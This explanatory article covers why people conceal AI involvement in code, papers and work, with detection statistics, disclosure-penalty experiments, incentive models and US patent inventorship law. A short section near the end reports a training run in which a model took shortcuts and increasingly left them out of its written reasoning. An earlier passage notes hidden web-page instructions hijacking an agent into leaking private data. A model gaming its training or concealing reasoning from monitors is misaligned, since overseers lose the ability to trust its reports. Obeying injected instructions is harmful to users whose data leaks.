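# Why people hide AI involvement and what that does to oversight records

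## What does it mean to hide AI involvement, and how can it be measured?

People now use AI systems to write code, research papers, news articles and official reports, but the records of that work often do not show it. Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, faces this problem when it counts security flaws that came from AI-written code. Its researchers take a published flaw, find the commit that fixed it, and trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them. A commit is a saved change to a software project, stored with an author, a date and a message. If the earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag, the researchers attribute the flaw to AI. If it names only a human author, they cannot tell whether that person typed the code, an AI agent wrote it without leaving a tag, or somebody deleted the tag. In The Register's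 *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. Zhao thinks AI wrote much of its code, but the team could confirm AI involvement for only about 20 of the flaws.

AI involvement means any contribution by an AI system to a work, a decision or an action, from light editing to full authorship. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a study of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, divides it into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the authors used AI to get feedback on the design, implement methods, do analysis and edit. At level 4, an AI agent planned and ran the experiments and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step, and at level 5 even the ideas came from AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier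 models need only one text*, judge ideas and wording separately, because a person can write up a model's ideas in their own words and a model can polish a person's writing. A rule about "AI-generated text" would cover an essay that a model polished but not one in which a person wrote up a model's ideas.

A disclosure is a statement by a person or organisation that AI contributed. A provenance record is stored information on who or what produced a work, when and with which tools. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what did each step. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, defines an audit trail as having to be "independently verifiable". A disclosure has no such backing and depends on somebody's willingness to make it. It can also satisfy a rule while giving the reader very little information. *Expectations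 and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that one AI statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions.

### Concealment and ordinary silence

Hiding AI involvement means knowingly omitting, removing or relabelling evidence of it, or preventing that evidence from being created. The simplest way is omission, as when a form asks about AI use and an author who used it leaves the box empty. Someone can also remove a mark that a tool added automatically, such as the co-author tag on a commit. Relabelling keeps the event in the record but changes its stated cause. For example, a company whose AI agent deleted a customer's files could log the loss as a configuration error, or as a mistake by the employee who was watching the agent. A person can also prevent a record from being created by switching off logging before starting work, or by consulting a chatbot on a private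 phone and typing in the result by hand. An investigator can't recover a log that was never kept, whereas a deleted tag may survive in an older copy of the project.

All four forms require that the person knows AI contributed and means to keep that out of the record. Non-disclosure is a broader term that covers any missing statement, whatever the reason, and much of it is innocent. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reports that 74% of students at one UK business school did not complete a mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. That figure may include students who were hiding something, students who forgot the box, and students who had not used AI and saw nothing to declare, but it does not separate them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) suggests that researchers stay silent partly because they do not know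 the new policies well or are unsure how much use calls for a statement. It also suggests that they worry an admission will make editors and reviewers doubt their work, which is the only one of these reasons that points to concealment.

Some uses of AI aren't covered by any disclosure rule, since a journal may exempt spelling and polishing or never ask about AI at all. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025 carried a disclosure, and most of those were published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. In the computer-science study, 64% of ICLR submissions carried a statement. Much of the difference in disclosure rates probably comes from who gets asked, though engineers may well use AI less than machine-learning researchers do.

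A missing statement shows that someone didn't disclose AI involvement, but not whether they forgot or hid it. To show concealment, an investigator needs more evidence, such as a tag that survives in an older copy, an admission, or a pattern in which statements are missing where disclosure would do the person the most harm.

### What the records are for

How much a gap in the record matters depends on how the record is used later. One use is finding the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer may have filtered the agent's inputs badly, or hidden instructions on a web page may have hijacked the agent. To determine the cause, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used.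 An investigator who does not know that an agent was involved will not ask for any of these.

Another use is comparing how often AI-written and human-written code has flaws, which requires researchers to know the origin of both the flawed code and the sound code. By March 2026, the Georgia Tech team had tied 74 vulnerabilities to AI, out of 43,849 advisories. Zhao told The Register that 74 is a lower bound and should not be read as a share of the total, because the remaining advisories include AI-written code that left no trace.

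Records also let an organisation trace everything a faulty system produced. Suppose a hospital learns that one version of a summarising tool sometimes leaves out a patient's allergies. It then has to find every summary from that version, and it can do so only if it recorded the tool, version and date even for summaries that looked fine at the time.

The last use is assigning responsibility. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need both the technical logs and the organisational context: who approved the system, what safeguards existed and how they changed after deployment. A report that blames "human error" can make an employee responsible for a choice that a manager or developer made.

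### Comparing detected use with declared use

Nobody can count hidden AI use directly, so researchers estimate it by comparing how much use they can detect with how much people declare. He and Bu did this for whole fields of research and put the ratio of detected to declared use at about forty to one in early 2025. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 100 individual articles that a detector had flagged and found a disclosure in five. Comparing totals shows the size of the gap in a field, but not whether the papers with statements are the ones AI helped to write. Checking flagged articles does link the two, but any mistakes the detector made carry over into the results.

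Both designs work best if detection and declaration pick up the same kind of use, and they may not. In a study of economics working papers, *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that a detector flagged only about one in seven papers with a disclosure, and that only about one in eight flagged papers had a disclosure. Four in five disclosures concerned coding, data work or analysis, which leave no trace in an introduction, while authors who had used AI only to edit their prose may have thought they had nothing to report. Subtracting declared use from detected use therefore does not measure hidden use, because some of the detected use was exempt from disclosure and an undeclared AI-written analysis script appears in neither number.

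Counting declarations is also prone to error. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, used a program to search the texts for declarations of AI use. About 80% of the passages the program flagged were real declarations, and it found 82% of the declarations in the texts.

### Estimates for groups of texts

There are two kinds of detection. Group-level methods estimate how much of a large collection AI wrote or edited, without judging any single text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed one for peer reviews, the reports in which experts assess a paper before publication. They gathered reviews from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, had a language model review papers from the same period, and measured how often each adjective occurred in the human and in the AI sentences. If $P$ is the human pattern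 and $Q$ the AI pattern, a collection in which AI produced a share $\alpha$ of the sentences follows the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q,$$

and a computer can search for the $\alpha$ that makes the observed words most probable. On test collections that the team had mixed in known proportions, the error stayed below 2.4%. On real reviews from four AI conferences the estimates ran from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

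An increase in certain words across thousands of sentences is evidence of AI use, but it can't identify any single review as AI-written. "Meticulous," for example, became about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence of ICLR's 2024 reviews, but human reviewers also used it before 2022.

The weak point is $Q$, because it depends on the model and prompt chosen to produce the AI texts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two teams used this approach on the same computer-science abstracts and got 18% and 35%. The paper's own method needs no AI texts. It counts how many papers contain a given word, extrapolates the 2018 to 2022 trend, and attributes the excess to AI.

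Take the word "these" in biomedical abstracts. On the old trend, 33% of abstracts would have contained it in December 2025, and 50% did. The surplus of 17 points is already a lower bound on AI use. A better bound follows from noticing that AI can only add the word to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which is 67% of them. If $q$ is the observed share, $p$ the expected share and $\beta$ the share of abstracts with AI help, then

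$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 0.25.$$

The true share is even higher, because many AI-edited abstracts do not contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore combine enough marker words that nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one, and estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers that month were AI-edited.

These figures rest on the assumption that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its earlier trends. But people may pick up words from chatbots, and they drop words that have become embarrassing. In papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, "delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Someone relying on "delve" to detect AI use would conclude that it had ended. Of 17 known marker words, 11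 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 still showed a doubling in 2026.

The methods also differ in what they count. Liang and colleagues found that simple proofreading barely changed their estimate, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues count any AI editing that leaves AI vocabulary in the text. He and Bu acknowledge that their mixture method, which is like Liang's, cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text it drafted. A high estimate of AI use therefore does not by itself show that rule-breaking is common.

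### Verdicts on single texts

Classifiers such as the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero label individual texts "human", "mixed" or "AI". The companies behind them train them on many human texts and AI-written counterparts. Two numbers summarize how well a classifier works: the share of AI texts it catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes how Zhao's team is building classifiers for code.

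A good way to measure a detector's false positive rate is to run it on texts written before ChatGPT existed. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, did this with 18,467 abstracts submitted by cancer researchers, and the detector flagged 40 (0.22%). It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, far more than false positives could explain.

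By November 2026 general-purpose AI models detected AI-written text as well as the specialised products did. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and a simple prompt, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging one of 9,687 human documents. Texts of mixed origin remain harder to identify. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, the best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the prose as AI's in 81% of cases. Russell and colleagues note that a "mixed" label on their newspaper articles does not show how AI was used. Such labels are also less reliable. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

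A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations, because the outcome depends on how common AI use is. Take 10,000 texts, of which AI wrote 10%, and a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 AI texts and 90 of the 9,000 human texts. Of its 990 flags, 90 are wrong, or about 9%. With the same detector and rarer AI use, the wrong flags take over:

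| AI-written texts among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

When AI wrote one text in a hundred, slightly less than half of the texts the detector flags are AI-written. A researcher can still estimate the total from the share of texts flagged, which is 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.89, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, gives the correct figure of 1%. The same detector can therefore measure AI use across a group even when its flags are too unreliable to justify accusing any individual.

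With the error rates that Desai and colleagues report, the problem nearly disappears for clear cases. If one text in a hundred were AI-generated, about 97 flags would be right for every one that was wrong. The problem returns when a rule permits some AI use. Several conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI models polished human-written reviews, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 accusations against people who had followed the rules. The same error inflates estimates of how many reviews AI generated. Pangram's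 makers put that share at 21% for ICLR 2026, and Saha and colleagues think the figure likely includes reviews in which AI had only a partial role.

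## Why does admitting AI use often cost more than staying silent?

Colleagues, clients and readers tend to trust people less after learning that they used AI, even when the work is the same. The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, credit or legal rights from admitting AI involvement. A self-interested person will leave AI out of the record if this penalty is larger than what they expect to lose by keeping quiet. Researchers usually measure the penalty by showing all participants the same piece of work, or the same description of a worker, and varying only the information about AI use.

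### Experiments on trust and reputation

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), on tasks that included writing e-mails, estimating tax refunds and designing graphics. Trust fell after a disclosure in every experiment. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

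As Glessmer (2025) points out in a commentary on the paper, the students trusted the professor more when a human teaching assistant helped with grading than when AI did, so they were probably not just reacting to delegation. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. The drop was smaller among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among frequent AI users. Trust fell most when someone kept quiet about using AI and a third party exposed them.

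Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, where legitimacy is the impression that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. They tested this in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* The 94 participants imagined working for a warehouse company and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a coworker. One group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a little under half a standard deviation apart. The disclosure also made the director seem less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that the director first seems unusual, which then makes readers doubt his or her effort and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine. But the order is hard to establish because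 participants gave all their ratings after a single disclosure. Readers may also mind AI less in an inventory report than in a document as personal as a dismissal notice.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), a team at Duke University, studied perceived laziness and competence rather than trust. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* reports their four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or a conventional one (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

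The second experiment tested whether observers really make such judgements. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other employees. The 384 descriptions also varied the employee's age, occupation and gender, and the penalty appeared regardless of all three.

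The penalty varied more in hiring. In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised e-mails. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, and evaluators thought AI users were slightly better suited to those tasks. Reif told Dolan that the evaluators knew nothing else about the people they judged, so an employee with a long record of hard work might be penalised less.

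Atlassian, which sells workplace software and so has an interest in companies adopting AI, ran an experiment with 961 American office workers in spring 2026. All of them read the same e-mail summarising a business proposal. When they saw a note that AI had helped, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the writer "10x lazier". If that ratio compares shares of evaluators, at most one in ten can have called the silent writer lazy, so the fall in recommendations is more informative. When writers said they had used AI to support the team and the client, 51% of evaluators were willing to recommend them, against 43% when writers said it had saved them time. Both groups did worse than writers who did not mention AI.

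*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that software engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author 9% less competent if they believed AI had helped.

In these experiments, people judged strangers and had little at stake. Backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter spend their own money. In August 2023, the site began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared projects whose descriptions contained AI-related keywords with all other projects, before and after the change. Relative to the other projects, AI projects raised 39.8% less money after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. The estimate assumes that funding for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the public grew more negative about AI after 2023, that would also have reduced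 funding for AI projects relative to the others. Randomised experiments with edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures support the idea that backers react to the statements themselves. People were less willing to pledge when a statement described more AI involvement, because they thought the creator was less competent.

### What people do when a rule requires disclosure

A disclosure rule doesn't remove the penalty for admitting AI use, and people can respond by giving up AI, accepting the penalty or hiding their use. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies of this choice, with 1,678 applicants and 477 evaluators. The applicants completed a small job application, with incentives to do well, and could use generative AI. When the researchers made disclosure mandatory, visible AI use fell substantially, but some applicants used AI in ways that avoided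 both detection and disclosure, which the paper calls shadow adoption. Human-resources professionals who didn't know about the AI use rated the covert users' applications highest. As more people learned of the tradeoff between better work and social disapproval, the number who chose to use AI covertly nearly doubled.

An employer who saw only the disclosures would conclude that the rule had reduced AI use by more than it really had, and could also misjudge the quality of AI-assisted work. Suppose 100 people apply. Sixty use no AI and score 60 on average, 20 disclose their AI use and average 70, and 20 hide it and average 80. Based on the disclosures, AI-assisted applications average 70 and the rest average 65, because the hidden users raise the average of the group that appears not to have used AI. The true averages are 75 and 60. The missing disclosures create a selective gap, meaning that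 data is missing for reasons related to what someone wants to measure. Here, it shrinks a 15-point difference to 5.

People who chose to use AI covertly may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. Someone who can edit a chatbot's draft until it no longer looks like one is probably a good editor. The covert users' high ratings therefore do not prove that AI, or hiding its use, improved their work. To separate the effect of AI from the skill of its users, researchers would have to assign people to covert use at random.

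A short job application also differs from a job. An applicant in an experiment has no manager who will later ask for the same quality in a meeting, no colleagues who can see the screen, and no employer who can inspect the software logs. Employees are more likely to be discovered, and they can lose their jobs if they are. But they also have months to learn what their managers notice. The experiment is therefore no basis for estimating how many employees hide their AI use. It does show that a disclosure requirement can lead some people to hide it, and that evaluators may unknowingly reward them for doing so.

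In a consulting firm study summarised by HEC Paris, analysts who used GPT without disclosing it were more likely to receive positive evaluations. Managers were also poor at recognising AI use, and 44% of them suspected it where there had been none.

Hiding AI use can also hurt an applicant's chances. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers nearly 7,500 applications to a large American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. In the 2025 cycle, most applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it. AI improved the writing, but these applicants were admitted less often than comparable applicants who had not used it. In an accompanying experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated. An evaluator's private suspicion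 can therefore hurt an applicant about as much as being caught.

### When hiding pays

A self-interested person who has used AI has to compare the cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of hiding it. Let $D$ be the cost of disclosure, $C$ the cost of being caught and $q$ the chance of discovery. Hiding pays when

$$qC < D, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{D}{C}.$$

If someone would lose 20 points of reputation by disclosing AI use and 50 by being caught hiding it, they lose less on average by hiding it whenever the chance of discovery is below 20/50, or 40%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from hiding is 5 points, a quarter of the loss from disclosing.

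In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing may be the better policy, because people are trusted least when others discover their AI use. That advice holds only if discovery is likely enough. In the example, being caught does two and a half times as much harm as disclosing, yet hiding still does less harm on average when the chance of discovery is below 40%. People who dislike deceiving others also feel bad about hiding, which may be why some disclose even when they could expect less harm from staying silent.

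Doubling the penalty for being caught to 100 points lowers the threshold to 20%, and so does halving the penalty for disclosure to 10. But the two changes can lead to different behaviour, because people can also stop using AI. Suppose AI saves someone work worth 15 points and the chance of discovery is 30%. If the penalty for being caught is 100, hiding carries an expected penalty of 30 and disclosure a penalty of 20. Both exceed the benefit, so the person gives up AI. If the penalty for being caught stays at 50 but the penalty for disclosure falls to 10, disclosing leaves a gain of 5 and hiding breaks even, so the person discloses. An engineering executive at Adidas described the first outcome in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, saying that engineers there stopped using AI when the company made them credit it.

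*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the drawbacks of disclosing AI use fall on the researcher who discloses it, while the benefits go to the research system as a whole. It compares hiring committees and journal editors, who rely on the record, to the buyers in George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets where only the seller knows the quality of the goods. If a committee cannot tell a skilled researcher from a skilled user of AI, a candidate's past papers are weaker evidence of what the candidate can do. An individual researcher has little reason to try to fix that by disclosing their own AI use.

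Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, put the same choice into a formal model of a content platform such as YouTube. A human-made video has quality 1 and costs $c$ to produce. An AI-made video has quality $v$ and costs $\delta c$, where $\delta$ is less than 1. The platform keeps a share $r$ of the revenue. Viewers value a video with an AI label at only a fraction $f$ of its quality, and $f$ varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform detects hidden AI with probability $\beta$. It then imposes a penalty $p$, and viewers multiply the video's value by a further factor $k$, which is less than 1, because the creator deceived them. The payoffs are

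$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no AI:}\quad & (1-r)-c\\
\text{hide:}\quad & (1-r)\left[\beta(fkv-p)+(1-\beta)v\right]-\delta c\\
\text{disclose:}\quad & (1-r)fv-\delta c.
\end{aligned}
$$

The choice between hiding and disclosing AI use follows the rule above. A person who discloses loses $(1-f)v$, a person caught hiding it loses $(1-fk)v+p$, and $\beta$ is the chance of being caught.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a 60% detection rate, a trust factor of 0.8, a 30% commission and a production cost of 0.5. The penalty is a fraction of the revenue from a human-made video. If AI also matches human quality and halves the production cost, and $f$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas divide creators as follows.

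| Penalty for hidden AI | Use no AI | Hide AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |

Creators avoid AI when their audiences strongly dislike it and disclose it when their audiences hardly mind. Hiding is most attractive between these extremes, where an AI label would hurt the creator a lot but AI is still worth using. In this example, a penalty of 0.11 is enough to end hiding. About half of the creators who had been hiding AI switch to disclosing it, and the other half stop using it.

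The platform wants to maximise revenue, so it will sometimes tolerate some hiding. Once AI videos are good enough, labels and penalties reduce engagement by more than they are worth, and the platform's best penalty is zero. In the model, a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. A journal or a safety regulator that needs accurate records would choose differently. The model also assumes that creators whom the detector wrongly flags can clear themselves at no cost, so it understates the cost of enforcement.

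### Why silence arouses so little suspicion

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that people can't protect themselves by staying silent. Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove the quality at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the seller with a 10 gains by proving it. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers average only 5, so the seller with a 9 gains by proving it, and so on down the scale. In the end, only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has the lowest quality.

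Where AI use carries a penalty, people who worked without it have good news to disclose. By this argument, they should all offer proof, and readers should conclude that anyone who stays silent used AI.

Staying silent is often safer than admitting AI use, partly because readers draw no conclusion from silence unless they already wonder whether AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann write in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* that people who don't disclose can still appear to follow accepted practices. Readers expect a human to have done the work, and nothing prompts them to reconsider. The same default appeared in a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, reported in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*. The researchers told some jobseekers that AI would match them with employers, told others that a human would, and told a control group nothing about the matching. Participation was about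 a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others, so the jobseekers who were told nothing behaved like those who expected a human.

The argument also requires writers to be able to prove they did not use AI, which is hard. Anyone can add "written without AI" to an essay, including a writer who used it. The detectors described earlier provide some evidence about finished text but little about ideas or analysis. Because many forms have no question about AI, readers cannot tell whether a silent author avoided the question or was never asked.

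As AI use spreads, people should become less likely to assume that a human did the work. In a survey that Atlassian ran alongside its experiment, 94% of 1,006 American office workers said they used AI at work, and a manager who knows this has little reason to assume that a silent employee did not. If silent people in the earlier example lost 10 points from suspicion alone, hiding would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery were below 20%. But the suspicion would also fall on people who had used no AI, like the ones the consulting managers wrongly suspected.

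### Where the penalty is smaller or absent

When readers are already suspicious, disclosure can be better than leaving them to guess. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three versions of research paper abstracts: the human original, an AI-edited version and one that AI had generated from the full paper. The researchers told readers which version was which in half of the design and asked them to guess in the other half. Readers could not reliably identify AI's involvement, but their guesses, right or wrong, affected how they judged clarity and credibility. They rated the AI-edited abstracts most favourably, including on trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones least favourably. An author who used AI only for editing might therefore benefit from saying so if readers would otherwise suspect that AI had written everything.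 This is an inference from the readers' preferences, and it depends on readers believing the author.

Disclosure also seems to carry little penalty when the reader is an AI system. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* had AI models review 150 real conference submissions after replacing only the text of the AI-use section. Admitting to writing help, AI-written code or AI research help made no significant difference to the ratings. Every model gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work. Authors who used AI heavily would therefore still get higher ratings by describing its role as assistance.

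The effect of giving details is less clear. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, trust scores and subscriptions fell after detailed disclosures but not after one-line ones. That result would encourage news organisations to say as little as possible, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect from one-line disclosures. On Kickstarter, Wang and Liang found that explicit and authentic-sounding statements softened the penalty, while very enthusiastic ones made it worse. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, quoted in The Next Web, combined the results of 13 studies across many jobs and thinks that managers who get no details tend to assume the AI did most of the work. Perhaps details help when they show that a person kept control, and hurt when they draw attention to tasks that readers expected a person to do.

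Workplace culture matters too. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants who said their teams celebrated AI use. These participants also rated AI users as more efficient than people who had not mentioned AI. Atlassian did not assign people to these teams, so the participants on them may have liked AI already.

Nearly 80% of the workers in Atlassian's survey said they were entirely open about AI with managers and peers. This seems inconsistent with a large penalty for admitting AI use, but people who conceal it at work may also conceal it in a survey. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Its own interviews with office workers describe people who kept quiet about AI because they feared colleagues' disapproval,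 even when they could see that others were using it.

### Reasons to overstate AI use

Some employers reward AI use, which gives staff a reason to exaggerate it. A company can measure how heavily each employee uses AI by counting tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The Next Web reports that employees soon learned to send chatbots pointless questions to look like heavy users, and that Amazon scrapped an internal leaderboard that ranked token use. Token counts record real activity, but they would mislead an investigator who took them as a measure of AI's contribution to the work.

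Managers can also overstate AI's role. The Next Web reports that Aubrey spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present it to senior leadership as if Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had done the work, then told the room that she had built it in a minute with AI. Her next annual review was lukewarm, and her boss admitted that the episode had counted against her. Companies can also mislead people about the AI in their products, which investors call AI washing. Wang and Liang found that worries about AI washing made crowdfunding backers less willing to pledge.

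The same employee can face both pressures if she is rewarded on a leaderboard for heavy AI use and penalized for it in her performance review. She might run up her token count but leave AI out of the account of her best project. These errors don't cancel out, because the company's records would then overstate how much AI the staff use and still not show which pieces of work it shaped.

### An analogy from model training

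Penalising an admission can have a similar effect on an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As with the job applicants, the visible count made the behaviour look rarer than it was. This is only an analogy, because the applicants knew the rule and chose to evade it, whereas training can favour reasoning that omits the shortcut without the model deciding to hide anything.

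## Do patent and copyright rules reward leaving AI out of the record?

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually until 20 years after the application, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Copyright protects books, pictures, music and software against copying. In the United States only humans can be inventors or authors, so an applicant who credits an AI system with the work may lose some or all of these rights. A patent on a successful drug can be worth billions of dollars, so an applicant who admits AI's role could lose far more than people did in the experiments on reputation.

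### How US law decides who invented something

Every US patent application must name the inventors, and each inventor normally signs a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. The application's numbered claims define what the owner will control. A chemist might claim a molecule in claim 1 and a method of making it in claim 2. Someone who contributed to only one claim is still an inventor, but every claim needs at least one human inventor.

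To be an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) takes its definition of conception from court rulings. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) requires the inventor to have formed a definite idea of how to solve the problem. Knowing what to aim for, or how to look for an answer, is not enough. The idea must be so complete that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

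An inventor does not have to know that the idea will work. Goldstein and Holman's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law review article by two patent lawyers, gives the example of the HIV drug AZT. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using it against the virus, and researchers at the National Institutes of Health later confirmed its antiviral activity. A court held that the company's scientists had already conceived the invention, so the government researchers were not co-inventors.

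When several people work together, courts decide who counts as a joint inventor using a three-part test from a 1998 case, Pannu v. Iolab. A person must meet all three parts to qualify. They must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, their contribution must be "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention, and they must do more than explain what experts already know.

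A court can usually correct a patent that names the wrong people. If it can't, the patent is invalid. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, applied this rule to Fortress Iron, a company that designs fences and railings. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the company had left a Chinese inventor off its applications. When the company later tried to correct the patents, nobody could find the inventor. The law requires a hearing for everyone a correction concerns, so the court could not correct the patents, and they were invalid.

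Fortress Iron did not involve AI, but lawyers quickly saw how it might apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) points out that a missing human inventor might be found, but no court can add an AI system to a patent. If a lawsuit revealed that AI alone had conceived an invention, no one could replace the wrongly named human. Goldstein and Holman think a patent could fail in the same way when AI supplied an essential part of the idea rather than all of it.

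The USPTO said in 2024 that leaving an AI system off a patent's list of inventors is not an error if a human contributed enough to each claim, because the law requires applicants to name only the human inventors. That reasoning protects a patent on something a person and an AI system invented together, but not one on an invention that no person conceived.

### What happened when Stephen Thaler named an AI

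Stephen Thaler, an American AI researcher, built a system named DABUS and credited it with inventing a food container and an emergency light. He applied for patents in several countries as test cases. The American application listed DABUS as the inventor and described it as an artificial intelligence that had "autonomously generated" the invention (Crouch, 2020). The USPTO refused to examine the application.

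According to Oblon's *Creation vs. Conception*, Thaler told the patent office that naming a human who had not conceived the invention would break the federal law against false statements. He also argued that if DABUS could not be the inventor either, nobody could, and the invention would pass into the public domain as soon as he disclosed it. The office denied his petitions in April 2020, and a district court upheld the decision in 2021.

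In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit also ruled against Thaler. It noted that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being, and found no sign that Congress meant anything else. The court did not decide whether people could patent inventions they made with AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

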